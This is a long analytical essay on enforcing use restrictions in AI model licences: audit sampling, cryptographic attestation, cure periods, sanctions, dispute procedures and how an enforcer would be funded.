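Brundage and colleagues call these cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought the upper two levels might be feasible in 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. The framework is still largely a design, with only a few early pilots at the lowest level.

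Even the cheapest of these audits would bankrupt the comic-book studio. A licence check can cost much less because it covers a short list of duties, whereas a frontier audit covers everything from cyberattacks to the theft of weights. But the enforcer should follow frontier audits in stating how much assurance a verifier's conclusion gives. "We could not get banned pictures past the filter in three weeks of testing" is a much weaker finding than "we drew 3,000 records at random from a complete log and found no violations".

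The two lower levels can catch mistakes but are unlikely to catch a company that lies. If the enforcer suspects deception, a review at either level could do harm by certifying a dishonest company as compliant.

Certificates also need conditions because, as Brundage and colleagues note, a small change such as relaxing a filter can greatly affect how easily people misuse a system. The web company's certificate should name the model version and filter settings that the verifier checked, and it should lapse if the company makes an important change without telling anyone.

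### How many records to check

Suppose the web company keeps a complete log and the verifier draws pictures from it at random. If a fraction *f* of the records violates the terms, each draw has a probability of 1 − *f* of being clean. The probability that *n* draws are all clean is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If one record in 1,000 violates the terms, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including a violation. A sample of 3,000 raises the chance to about 95%, and 4,600 to 99%. The size of the log hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a company with ten million records doesn't need a larger sample than one with 100,000.

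A site can have violations even if a sample of its records shows none. After checking 3,000 records without finding a violation, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about one in 1,000. If the site makes a million pictures a month, almost 1,000 of them could still be violations. If the rate were one in 100,000, the verifier would have to check about 300,000 records for a 95% chance of finding a violation.

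The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only 70%, the chance of finding a violation among 3,000 records falls from 95% to 88%, and the verifier needs about 4,300 records to bring it back to 95%.

The verifier can save effort by sampling where violations are most likely. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is harassing, and all the harassing pictures are among the one in 20 that start from an uploaded photograph of a real person. The rate within that group is then one in 50, so checking about 150 records from it gives a 95% chance of finding a violation. The verifier should still sample some of the other pictures, in case some of those are harassing too.

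All these figures depend on the verifier choosing the records. If the company picks 3,000 clean ones, the chance of finding a violation is zero. Less obviously, if the company deletes 90% of the offending records before allowing a random draw from the rest, the chance falls from 95% to about 26%.

To prevent this, the licence could make the company send the enforcer a cryptographic hash of each record on the day it is created. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different hash. Weeks later, the verifier would choose hashes from the list, and the company would have to produce the matching records. Any record it could not produce would count against it.

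Hashes don't help if the company never logs a picture. The verifier can test for this by making pictures through ordinary accounts and checking that they all appear in the log. If the company leaves out a tenth of its records at random, the chance that 50 test pictures all appear is only about 0.5%. But a dishonest company would leave out the worst pictures, so some test requests should look like violations. For example, a verifier could ask for humiliating pictures of a colleague who has agreed to take part.

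Billing records provide another check, because if a company charged for a million pictures, its log should not list only 800,000. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar comparisons for high-level audits, along with protected channels and rewards for employees who report concealment.

### Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust a company's own account of its systems. Many modern processors can run a program in a secure enclave, a sealed area with encrypted memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. When the enclave starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software inside and signs it with a secret key, producing a statement called an attestation. Anyone who checks the signature learns that a genuine chip is running exactly that software.

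*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for testing AI models in this way. The developer loads an encrypted model into the enclave and the auditor loads encrypted test questions, so neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and publishes an attestation that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. When someone uses the model, another attestation links their request and the answer to the same model and score. A company therefore can't secretly serve customers a different model from the one that passed the test.

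Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights in the enclave, at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The uncompressed model cost $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. The enclave was therefore about 48 times as expensive and about 110 times slower, mostly because this type of enclave cannot use a GPU. On an ordinary processor without the enclave, the compressed model cost $2.61, so the enclave itself roughly doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure GPUs to reduce the total overhead to perhaps a factor of five. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried secure GPUs with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

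An attestation is only as reliable as the chip. Users have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this dependence on hardware. It proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The web company could publish a hash of its model and later prove that a model with that hash produced a certain picture, without showing anyone the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model. Schnabl and colleagues describe one such system as "orders of magnitude slower" but do not give a price.

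Neither method reveals what anyone used the model for, since a birthday card and a humiliating picture would both have valid proofs. Attestation would be more useful for checking safeguards. If the filter ran inside the enclave with the model, the company could prove that every request there had passed through it. That would be good evidence of compliance with a clause like the one in the FLUX terms, though the filter might still let through a picture that looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know the colleague.

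The proof also covers only the requests that go through the enclave, so the company could secretly run a second, unfiltered copy on another server. AAL-4 audits would address this by accounting for all of a company's computing hardware, and even destroying some chips to look for tampering. That would be far too much for a website that sells pictures.

Schnabl and colleagues' design also makes enforcement harder because, to protect users' privacy, it wipes the enclave's memory for each new session and stores nothing permanently. The user receives the signed record of a request, but a customer who has harassed someone has no reason to hand it over. A licence that requires attestation should therefore also require a log.

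### Models on private machines

Every method described so far needs either a service that outsiders can use or a company that has agreed to an audit. If the customer downloads Stable Diffusion and makes the humiliating pictures on a home computer, nobody else receives the request, and the software doesn't have to keep a record of it. Even if CompVis added an audit clause to its licence, the clause would not bind someone who got the model from a friend.

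The same is true of an employer that runs a model on its own network to watch its staff. Employees may suspect that they are being monitored, but an outside verifier has no account to open or website to test.

A court can order people to hand over evidence such as logs, but only if the evidence exists and the enforcer already has some reason to suspect them. In the United States, a plaintiff generally has to file a plausible claim before it can demand the other side's documents. In intellectual property cases, EU law lets courts secure evidence before a lawsuit starts, but this may not help if the weights have no copyright and the claim rests on a contract.

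Tracking software, which Black Forest Labs can require, works for a business that wants to keep its licence, but someone who intends to break the terms can run the weights with different software. The duty to delete a model has a similar weakness, because a verifier can confirm that the files are gone from one machine but not that nobody kept a copy.

McDuff and colleagues expect some developers to make their models bad at certain harmful tasks before release, so that they depend less on checking users afterwards. This may stop casual misuse, but Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that a model normally doesn't show. They recommend fine-tuning as a tool for auditors, but people who download the weights can use it too.

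An enforcer can therefore realistically promise to check public services and businesses that have accepted an audit clause. For models on private machines, it would have to rely on pictures that become public, people who report them and, occasionally, court orders.

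## From a finding to a remedy

Suppose CompVis releases a new image model under a licence that names an enforcer, and the web company accepts it. A verifier then confirms that the company never bound its customers to the use restrictions and ignored the colleague's complaint about the humiliating pictures, which are still on its site. The enforcer can write to the company, give it time to fix the problem, publish the finding, end the licence, and finally go to court or arbitration. The early steps need only the contract, but the later ones achieve little without a court or a business that hosts the model.

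### Private notice and a reply

Free-software enforcers have the most experience with the early steps. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Principles of Community-Oriented GPL Enforcement* hold that most violations are mistakes, so an enforcer should mainly teach the violator how to comply. The enforcer checks the report before accusing anyone, then writes to the violator in private, because public accusations are more likely to end in a long lawsuit. If a company uses the confidentiality to stall, the enforcer can go public after ample warning. Before closing the case, the enforcer examines all the relevant software so that neither side discovers another violation later.

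Anyone can send such a letter, even without a contract. The letter to the web company should quote the clause, include dated copies of the sign-up page and the complaint, and explain what would fix the breach. The company might answer that customers accept the restrictions on another page, or that it has a private agreement with CompVis, like the one behind Cursor's use of Kimi. Only a court can force the company to reply, but the licence can treat failure to reply as a breach, just as it can treat refusal of an audit as one.

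The Principles put compliance before money because copyleft exists to give users the source code, and paying the copyright holder doesn't do that. An enforcer may ask a violator to pay for the time it spent on the case, but it must not accept money to overlook a violation. Ideally, it refuses any payment until the company has fixed the problem and promised in writing to comply in future. Putting compliance first also makes sense for AI. The colleague needs the pictures taken down, which a payment from the web company to CompVis would not achieve.

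The Principles set no fixed rules for when to escalate, on the grounds that "rigidity impedes success". That suits a charity with a few cases at a time, but a body with power over thousands of licensees should publish its steps and deadlines. Otherwise, companies cannot tell whether it treats them and their competitors alike.

### Time to put things right

Under version 2 of the GPL, a violator loses its licence at once and permanently. A company that has corrected an honest mistake still needs forgiveness from every copyright holder, and Linux, which uses this version, has thousands. Version 3 gives violators two ways back:

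- If a copyright holder notifies a company of a violation for the first time and the company fixes it within 30 days, it keeps its licence permanently.
- If a company stops the violation by itself, it gets its licence back provisionally. The licence becomes permanent again if the copyright holder doesn't complain within 60 days.

In November 2017 Facebook, Google, IBM and Red Hat promised to apply these terms to their code under version 2 as well (The Register, *Facebook, Google, IBM, Red Hat give GPL code scofflaws 60 days*, 2017). Software projects can make the same promise with SPDX's *GPL Cooperation Commitment 1.0*. Whoever signs it agrees to offer the cure terms before starting or continuing a lawsuit over a terminated licence, unless the other side sued first. The promise is irrevocable and binds anyone who later acquires the copyrights.

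Red Hat's *Increasing Stability and Predictability in Open Source License Compliance* argues that a cure period gives distributors a reason to look for their own mistakes. Companies were also worried about Patrick McHardy, a Linux developer who demanded money over small violations. Black Duck, which sells licence-checking software, describes the violations as easily fixed technical faults and says that many companies committed to offering a cure period to curb such claims. The commitment could not stop McHardy himself, because it binds only those who sign it. The companies behind it also use a lot of other people's GPL code, so they had their own reasons to prefer gentle enforcement.

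An AI licence could adopt the 30-day period with two changes. Version 3 counts first violations separately for each copyright holder, so a company that broke ten developers' licences could get ten 30-day periods. A common enforcer could count notices across all its developers and allow only one. The time allowed should also depend on the harm. Source code is still useful when it arrives late, but the colleague's workmates will remember the humiliating pictures even after they are removed. Thirty days is reasonable for rewriting terms of service, but the web company should remove the pictures within 48 hours.

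Vendrov and Kozak ask how a violator could return to good standing, but don't answer. Under the GPL, restoration is automatic, which has the advantage that the enforcer can't demand a favour in exchange for it.

### The price of patience

Cure periods reward companies that wait to comply. Suppose the web company saves $20,000 a month by not employing anyone to handle complaints, and the enforcer takes 50 months to find out. If the company then complies within 30 days and owes nothing, it keeps $1 million that an honest competitor would have spent. The Conservancy concedes in its Principles that if compliance is the only penalty, "bad actors will just wait for an enforcement action before even reading the GPL".

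Their solution is to charge for the enforcer's time, but this comes to far less than $1 million. An AI enforcer could go further by offering the free cure period only to companies that made a genuine mistake. A company that had ignored fifty complaints would have to pay as well as comply. The enforcer would need evidence of what the company knew, which is one reason the licence should require companies to keep the complaints they receive.

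### Publishing the finding

If the deadline passes and nothing has changed, the enforcer can publish its findings and withdraw any certificate it has given the company, without anyone's permission. Losing a certificate could be serious if advertisers or large customers insist on one. The enforcer can also warn other developers, but it should leave each of them to decide what to do, because organised boycotts raise competition law problems.

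The company may sue the enforcer for defamation. In the United States, it would normally have to prove that the statement was false and that the enforcer was at least careless. In England, the enforcer would have to prove that the statement was true, although a company can sue only if the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, it serious financial loss.

Careful wording reduces the risk of defamation. "On 3 March, we opened an account without being asked to accept the use restrictions" is much easier to prove than "This company helps people harass their colleagues". An accusation based only on a provenance test is especially risky, because an unrelated model can fail one. The licence can also include the company's consent to the publication of final decisions. Consent is normally a defence to defamation, but people who never accepted the licence haven't given it.

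### Ending the licence

The enforcer can suspend or terminate the licence by sending a notice, if the licence gives it that power. Stable Diffusion's existing licence is a poor model because it has no cure period and its copyright permission is "irrevocable", so a violator could argue that they lose nothing.

Terminating the licence could even help a company that violates it. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the company doesn't need permission to use them, and ending the contract might release it from its promises. The licence should therefore say that the use restrictions and the duty to cooperate with an audit continue as long as the company keeps a copy of the model. It could also require the company to delete its copies, but if the company refused, the enforcer would need a court order.

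A host can make termination effective without a court. If the web company rents access to the model from a host like Fireworks AI, the host can cut off that access in minutes. But doing so would lose the host a paying customer, so it will probably act on the enforcer's notices only if its own agreement with the developer requires it to.

Sites such as Hugging Face can help when somebody publishes a model without the restrictions, as the comic-book studio might. US copyright law protects a hosting site from liability if it promptly removes material after a valid infringement notice. The uploader can object, and the site then normally restores the files after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. A notice must assert that the files infringe a copyright, and a sender who knowingly misrepresents this can be liable for damages. Where the weights probably have no copyright, the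 enforcer would do better to ask the site to apply its own rules on licences and harmful content, though the site can refuse.

None of this recalls a model, because taking the files off one site doesn't affect the copies people have already downloaded or the models they have built from them. In 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, and a mirror soon appeared there. A car maker can write to the registered owners of a faulty car, but nobody has a list of everyone who holds a model's weights. In practice, a "recall" could only mean removing the official copies, asking hosts to stop running the model, and warning known users.

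### Going to court

A court can order the web company to bind its customers, remove the pictures and hand over evidence, and can punish it if it disobeys. Damages for breach of contract are harder to get, because they compensate the licensor's loss, and CompVis has hardly any since it gives the model away. The colleague has suffered real harm but is not a party to the contract.

Copyright law offers larger remedies, but only to the owner of a valid copyright. For works registered in time, a US court can award statutory damages of up to $30,000 per work, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. One model would probably count as one work, so even the maximum would be small compared with the $1 million that the web company saved. The owner can instead claim the profits from the infringement, which at best removes the company's gain.

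### Why the enforcer cannot simply fine

CAITE's host could collect a "fine" only if the licensee had agreed to pay it, and courts limit even agreed payments. Under the rule against penalty clauses, which the UK Supreme Court restated in 2015, a clause that applies on breach is unenforceable if it imposes a detriment "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party" in having the contract performed. The judges added that the innocent party has "no proper interest in simply punishing the defaulter" (quoted in Littleton Chambers, 2015).

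The rule allows some charges that exceed the loss. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the court found that neither clause was a penalty. One was an £85 charge for a driver who had overstayed in a free car park. The operator had lost almost nothing, but it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free for other shoppers. Someone enforcing an AI licence could similarly argue that they have an interest in protecting people from harassment, beyond any financial loss. US courts are usually stricter and ask whether the agreed sum was a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove. CompVis would struggle to meet that test because its loss would be tiny.

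A drafter can avoid the English rule by making the payment a price. If the contract doesn't oblige someone to do something, but only requires them to pay a sum if they don't, the sum can't be a penalty. For example, a licence could charge commercial users $50,000 a year and waive the fee for those that submit a verifier's certificate. This approach would be a mistake for the ban on harassment, because putting a price on harassment would in effect allow it.

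### How large a sanction would deter?

Suppose the web company gains $1 million by breaking the licence and has a 10% chance of being caught and penalised. If the sanction is *S*, the company pays 0.1 × *S* on average. Breaking the licence loses money on average only if this exceeds $1 million, so the sanction must be more than $10 million. In general, the sanction must exceed the gain divided by the chance of being penalised.

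| Chance of being caught and penalised | Sanction that cancels a $1 million gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | $10 million |
| 20% | $5 million |
| 50% | $2 million |
| 80% | $1.25 million |

A court might well refuse to enforce the first of these, because nine tenths of the $10 million would make up for the times violators escape, which looks a lot like punishment. Many companies also couldn't pay it, and a company that would go bankrupt at $3 million wouldn't be deterred any further by $10 million.

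Raising the chance of a penalty therefore deters violations more than raising the fine set in the licence. That chance is the product of the rates of detection, proof and collection. For example, if the enforcer detects half of all violations, proves 40% of those and collects the fine in half of the proven cases, the chance is 10%. Doubling any one of these rates halves the fine needed to deter violations. Better record-keeping by licensees might double the rate of proof, and rewards for informants might double the rate of detection.

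Other losses count as well. If a published finding would cost the company $3 million in business, the payment would need to be only $2 million at a 20% chance of being caught. The rule on penalties doesn't limit what customers do after reading a true report.

Leniency for companies that report themselves has a more mixed effect. Suppose a company gains $1 million from a breach and has a 10% chance of having to pay $2 million, the most a court would enforce. It expects to pay $200,000 on average, so an offer to settle for $100,000 might persuade it to confess. But it would keep $900,000 of its gain, and a company planning a breach could count on the same offer. If the enforcer demanded the whole $1 million, no company in this position would confess. Leniency is best for accidental breaches, where the company has gained little and mainly wants to settle the matter.

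Offering leniency to the first company to report works better when several businesses know about the violation. If the web company, its host and an advertising agency that buys its pictures all share responsibility, each has to worry that one of the others will report first. If this raised the chance of a penalty to 50%, a $2 million sanction would cancel the gain from the violation. Competition authorities use the same method against price-fixing cartels. Leniency would do nothing about a violation that only one company knows of.

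### A private tribunal for domain names

The internet's domain-name system shows that a private procedure can settle large numbers of disputes through contracts. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates domain names, requires every registrar of names such as .com to include the *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (2026), or UDRP, in its customer contracts. The policy, which dates from 1999, can be used by a trademark owner against someone who has registered a similar name in bad faith, for instance to impersonate the owner's company.

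The trademark owner files a complaint with one of five approved providers. The registrar locks the domain name, and its holder has 20 days to respond. A panel of one or three experts must decide within 14 days, from written submissions alone. The trademark owner wins only by showing that the name is confusingly similar to the trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. The panel can cancel the name or transfer it, but cannot award money. Few losers go to court, although NIPC Law's *Introduction to Domain Name Dispute Resolution* (2015) explains that either side can, and that registrars wait ten business days before carrying out a decision to give the loser time to do so.

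The largest provider is the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. It handled a record 6,282 domain cases in 2025, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). WIPO-ICA (2025), a review by WIPO and an association of domain-name investors, reports that all providers together have resolved more than 125,000 UDRP cases. It calls the UDRP effective for clear cases and recommends against a complete overhaul. WIPO has an obvious interest in this conclusion, though the investors often have to defend against UDRP complaints.

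The UDRP owes much of its success to the registrars, who control the domain names and must carry out the decisions. Even so, *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices* (Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues, 2026) found that transfers took 28 business days on average, and that the losing parties kept almost 2,800 malicious domains for up to four months after a panel had ordered their transfer. An AI enforcer has no equivalent of a registrar once a model's weights are on a company's own computers. It could create something similar only for hosted models, by getting the hosts to agree to carry out its decisions.

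### Is the UDRP biased?

The complainant chooses the provider, so providers that want business have a reason to favour complainants, much like the New York garages that wanted drivers to come back. Adjibi and colleagues examined 90,153 disputes and found signs of "forum shopping" in almost a third. Trademark owners' lawyers tended to switch providers in ways that tracked how often complainants had won at each one. This pattern doesn't prove that any panel decided a case wrongly. The study also found 43 cases with a potential conflict of interest. Georgia Institute of Technology's *Comments on the Initial Report of the WIPO-ICA UDRP Review Project Team* (2025) describe four busy panelists who had each been both a panelist and a lawyer for the same complainant, on average within three years.

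Most domain holders never respond to the complaint, and nearly all of them lose. *The Cost of Silence*, by Adjibi, Kleiman and colleagues, analysed 42,306 disputes over single domain names since 2015. Holders won 53% of cases when they had a lawyer, 26% when they represented themselves and 2.7% when they did not respond. Some of this gap does not reflect unfairness, because a fraudster who has registered a bank's name has no defence and no reason to reply.

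To separate the two explanations, the researchers used language models to extract the facts each panel had relied on, then grouped cases with similar facts. In 241 groups, every holder who responded had won, yet holders who didn't respond had lost 1,359 cases. This is worrying, but the 1,359 figure probably overstates the injustice. The 241 groups belong to a larger set of 356 in which responding holders did better. That set contained only 577 contested cases, fewer than two per group, so "every holder who responded" may often mean one person. Two panels can also mention the same fact, such as an offer to sell the name, in cases that otherwise differ.

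Panels also gave fewer facts to support their decisions when the holder had not responded. In those cases, they explained some points more fully when they ruled against the complainant, who had paid the fee. Many small licensees will not answer letters from a body enforcing AI licences, so it should expect the same temptation to justify its decisions less fully.

Complainants have won less often before larger panels since the early years. A 2001 study by the law professor Michael Geist, summarised on the mailing list Politech, found that complainants won 83% of cases decided by a single panelist, whom the provider chose, and 60% of those decided by three. The parties tend to ask for three panelists in harder or more valuable cases, which could explain part of the difference.

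Everyone on the WIPO-ICA team supported an internal appeal in principle, but they did not agree on the details. Nominet, which runs the .uk domain, already has one. In 2024 the parties appealed only 4 of its 237 decisions, so an appeal stage need not be expensive. Nominet values the appeal stage partly because panelists know somebody may check their work. The team rejected a rule that the loser pays the winner's costs, since fraudsters would rarely pay and the burden would fall mostly on complainants. It could not agree on how to ensure panelists are neutral.

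### The Hippocratic License

The Hippocratic License, a software licence that forbids users to violate human rights, applies a private procedure to questions much closer to harassment. Version 2.1, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Hippocratic License v2.1*, required users to act consistently with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the UN Global Compact, a set of principles for businesses. If the licensor and a user disagreed about whether the user had complied, they had to go to arbitration, in which a private judge makes a binding decision. The arbitrator would follow the Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration, which were designed for disputes about abuses by companies.

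Normally one arbitrator would hear the case, and the submissions, evidence and decision would be public. A user who refused to take part would lose the licence immediately, so the licensor would not have to ask a court to force anyone into arbitration. But as with any termination, the user could keep running the software, having lost only the legal permission to do so.

Arbitration would suit an AI enforcer in some ways. The parties can choose an arbitrator who understands AI, and more than 170 countries have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards. But the arbitrator's authority comes from the agreement, so it doesn't extend to a stranger who copied the model or to a site that hosts it. An arbitrator's fees could also exceed the value of a small case. The full procedure would make sense for a dispute with a large licensee over what "harassment" means, but would be excessive for a missing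 notice on a hobbyist's model.

The arbitration clause doesn't seem to have led to a published case before the drafters dropped it. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Hippocratic License v3.0* (2021) has none. It gives a violator 30 days after notice to remedy the harm, and ends the licence at once if a court or another body with legal authority finds a violation. It also lets people who were harmed sue for themselves if the user's supply chain directly affected them. Corporate Accountability Lab's *Hippocratic License 3.0 (HL 3.0)* presents this as the licence's most distinctive feature, because other ethical licences seldom offer victims anything. A similar clause could let the colleague sue the web company without waiting for the enforcer. A court would still have to accept that a licence can create such a right, and *Vizio* shows that arguing this can take a long time.

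### A fair hearing for the licensee

An outside decision-maker, drawn at random like the verifiers and bound by the same rules on conflicts of interest, could decide whether the web company broke the licence. The enforcer's investigators should not decide this, because people who have spent months building a case rarely conclude that they were wrong. Neither side should choose the dispute-resolution provider, whereas under the UDRP the complainant does.

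The company should receive all the evidence against it, including the error rate of any technical test, and have at least 20 days to respond. An informant's name can stay secret, but the decision-maker should not rely on an accusation the company cannot answer. Urgent measures, such as hiding the humiliating pictures, can come first if the company gets a hearing soon afterwards.

The notice has to reach someone who will read it. The WIPO-ICA team found that some domain holders ignore messages from an unfamiliar provider, and recommended that registrars also write to them. Hugging Face or the company's host could likewise forward the enforcer's notice. If there is still no reply, the decision-maker should test the evidence as strictly as in a contested case and give full written reasons. The yearly outside review of the enforcer's files should include some of these uncontested decisions, since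 nobody else is likely to challenge them.

An appeal could go to three new decision-makers, for a fee that a small studio can afford and that is refunded if the appeal succeeds. They should normally consider only the existing evidence, so that neither side holds back its best evidence for the appeal. The enforcer should delay publication and termination until the appeal deadline has passed, and the company should remain free to go to court. The colleague should also be able to appeal if the first decision-maker finds that the company did nothing wrong.

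## Paying for enforcement and getting developers to join

The enforcer described above would have to pay investigators, lawyers, verifiers and outside decision-makers, and most of its cases would bring in no money. The web company, for example, may owe nothing if it takes down the humiliating pictures within 48 hours. Someone else would have to cover the enforcer's costs, and that funder may influence which violations it pursues.

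### What enforcement costs

The Software Freedom Conservancy is a charity that enforces licences for other people and publishes what it spends. Civic Intelligence's *Software Freedom Conservancy Inc* reproduces the charity's US tax return for the year to February 2025. The Conservancy spent $3.8 million that year and had eight employees, who cost about $163,000 each including benefits and payroll taxes. Most of the money went on software projects, internships and conferences. Licence enforcement cost $423,000, including work on a router designed to show manufacturers how to comply.

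The return describes the Vizio lawsuit under that heading but gives no separate figure for it. The charity spent $726,000 on legal fees for all its work, up from the $607,000 shown in Civic Intelligence's copy of the previous year's return. The $726,000 is more than the whole enforcement programme cost, so some of it must have been for other matters. The lawsuit has probably cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year. At $400,000 a year, the total over five years would be $2 million.

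The other side and the court control much of this cost. In *The story of the Vizio lawsuit*, Denver Gingerich, the Conservancy's director of compliance, counted 710 items on the docket in early 2026, some with hundreds of pages of exhibits. Vizio's lawyers had questioned him for ten hours. Kühn reports that the court called off the January pretrial hearing about an hour before the start because an older case needed more time. Lawyers have to prepare again for each new date.

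Lawsuits can be cheaper elsewhere. With the Conservancy's support, a German customer sued the router maker AVM for source code and got it. Gingerich estimates that this happened two or three years after the violation was discovered. The Conservancy paid less than $8,000 in enforcement grants in the year to February 2025, though it may have paid more in other years. German courts normally make the loser pay much of the winner's legal costs, so a defeat would have been more expensive.

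Enforcers may also have to repeat a successful effort when a company releases new products. Samsung once published full instructions for installing modified software on one of its televisions, but Gingerich says that other people's analyses suggest its newer models do not comply.

An AI enforcer would need more money than the Conservancy spends on enforcement, because it would also have to check conduct. The budget below is for a small enforcer. The staff and lawsuit figures are based on the Conservancy's accounts, and the others are guesses, such as about four weeks' work at $150 an hour for a licence check.

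| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Nine people at about $165,000 | $1.5 million |
| Lawsuit | One in progress | $500,000 |
| Licence checks | 20 at $25,000 | $500,000 |
| Back checks | Four at the same price | $100,000 |
| Technical testing | Test purchases, computing and storage | $200,000 |
| Other costs | Appeals, insurance and an office | $200,000 |
| Total | | $3 million |

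This budget is about seven times what the Conservancy spends on enforcement, but it pays for only 20 checks a year, while tens of thousands of models carry behavioural-use restrictions. The staff figure is probably too low, since engineers who can compare model weights earn high salaries in industry. One frontier audit at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels would use 10 to 20% of the budget.

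### Where the money could come from

Existing organisations rely on at least eight sources of money. The judgements about stability and bias in the table are rough.

| Source | Working example | Stability | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | The Conservancy and the FSF | Low to medium | Cases that appeal to donors |
| Membership dues | The BSA | High while large members stay | Members' commercial interests |
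| Licence fees | ASCAP, which keeps about a tenth of what it collects | High once many users pay | Large users, whom it hesitates to cut off |
| Audit fees paid into a pool | The central pool in the Gujarat experiment | High if audits are compulsory | Companies large enough to need an audit |
| Settlements | Patrick McHardy's GPL claims | Low; they dry up as compliance improves | Rich violators and easy cases |
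| Insurance | Hartford Steam Boiler, which insures boilers and inspects them | High where most companies buy cover | Harms that lead to insurance claims |
| Levies | Compulsory fees on US public companies, which fund their audit regulator | High until the law changes | Whatever the legislature cares about |
| Public grants | US government grants to groups that test landlords for discrimination | Low to medium | The current government's priorities |

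Software Freedom Conservancy's *Become a Sustainer Now!* says that individuals provide most of the organization's funding, which frees it from corporate pressure. In December 2026 the Conservancy was trying to raise $468,014, half of which other donors had promised in matching gifts. The full amount would cover about two thirds of a year's legal fees. The Vizio lawsuit won't replace that money, because the Conservancy isn't seeking damages. Gingerich explains that it chose not to partly to make clear to the judge that no sum of money could replace the source code. In the year to February 2025 the Conservancy earned $2,376 from litigation.

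The year-end appeals have been fairly steady. Software Freedom Conservancy's *2024 Fundraiser launches with historic match challenge!* (2024) announced $204,887 in matching pledges, and its *2025 Fundraiser launched with largest match yet!* (2025) records that the next appeal reached its goal of $503,878, including matching gifts. The FSF's LibrePlanet site carried a similar appeal for $400,000 that winter. But the Conservancy's total income fell by 41% in the year to February 2024, to $2.5 million, and it spent $2 million more than it received, covering the gap from reserves. A year later it still had $4.3 million, but donors had restricted the use of about three quarters of that.

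Donors also respond to some causes more than others. In the summer of 2026 the Conservancy raised more than $250,000 for a campaign over alleged violations by Bambu Lab, which makes 3D printers. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Right to Repair Fundraiser Goal Reached* (2026) says the money will help pay for a staff attorney. Unlike owners of 3D printers, people whose colleagues make humiliating pictures of them are not an organised group with a shared grievance, and many would rather not talk about what happened in a fundraising appeal.

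Insurers have their own reason to pay for checks. Hartford Steam Boiler has inspected the boilers it insures since the nineteenth century, because inspections cost it less than paying claims for explosions. An insurer that covered the web company against lawsuits might likewise pay for a verifier. But the insurer would care mostly about victims likely to sue, and the colleague may not be one of them.

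Governments can raise steadier funding. *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (Javanshir, Sackley and Irvine, 2026) proposes a UK levy on large AI developers, with one charge for training a model and another based on how much people use it. Most of the money would compensate writers, musicians and other rights holders, but some would pay for audits. Separate bodies would distribute the money and audit developers, so the auditors would have no direct interest in finding that a developer owes more. The levy is still only a proposal and would need an Act of Parliament.

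Grants are quicker to arrange, but they can also be lost more quickly. For decades the US housing department has funded private groups that send out people posing as tenants and sue landlords who discriminate. An AI enforcer would use test purchases in much the same way. In 2025 the department abruptly cancelled dozens of these grants.

### The same $3 million, raised three ways

Suppose 200 AI developers each pay $15,000 a year. If one leaves, the enforcer loses only 0.5% of its income, so no single member has much power over it. But in return for their fees, members would want action against companies that copy their models without credit, and they would object if the enforcer investigated a fellow member. These demands would often conflict, because many members would build on each other's models. The comic-book studio probably couldn't afford $15,000, so the enforcer might handle members'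 complaints first.

Alternatively, companies that use the licensed models could pay 0.1% of their revenue. If their combined revenue is $3 billion, this also raises $3 million. A company with $2 million in revenue would pay $2,000, and one with $1 billion, roughly the size of Cursor in late 2025, would pay $1 million. The enforcer would be reluctant to terminate the licence of a company that provided a third of its budget. It would have a financial incentive to check revenue reports, since a licensee that hid $500 million would owe $500,000, but not to pursue a harassment complaint against a free website, which would bring in nothing.

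The enforcer could also collect 30 settlements of $100,000 a year. Suppose it is choosing between two cases:

- A company has left the use restrictions out of its terms of service. The case costs $10,000 to bring and has an 80% chance of producing a settlement, so the enforcer gains $70,000 on average.
- The web company has ignored complaints about harassment. The case costs $150,000, because investigators must go through its records, and has a 40% chance of success. The enforcer loses $110,000 on average.

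An enforcer that depended on settlements for its income would have to pursue the missing clause nearly every time, even if its staff cared more about the harassment. It would also need violations to continue, because full compliance would benefit the public but bankrupt the enforcer.

Combining several sources of funding would limit each of these biases. The enforcer could charge developers dues that rise with their size, charge large commercial users a small fee, and ask foundations for the rest, taking no more than perhaps a tenth of its budget from any one funder. Settlements could cover the cost of a case, and anything left over could go to people harmed by AI, so that the staff who choose cases would gain nothing by preferring profitable ones.

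### Patrick McHardy's penalties

McHardy was a leading Linux developer in the 2000s and a member of the core team of Netfilter, the project behind Linux's firewall software. He later made claims in Germany against companies whose products contained Linux but did not meet the GPL's terms.

German copyright owners usually begin with a warning letter, in which they ask the company to sign a declaration promising to stop the violation and to pay a penalty if it happens again. The declaration can require more than the GPL does. Once a company has signed, its next mistake is a breach of contract for which it owes the penalty, and companies that sell many devices and updates are likely to make another mistake.

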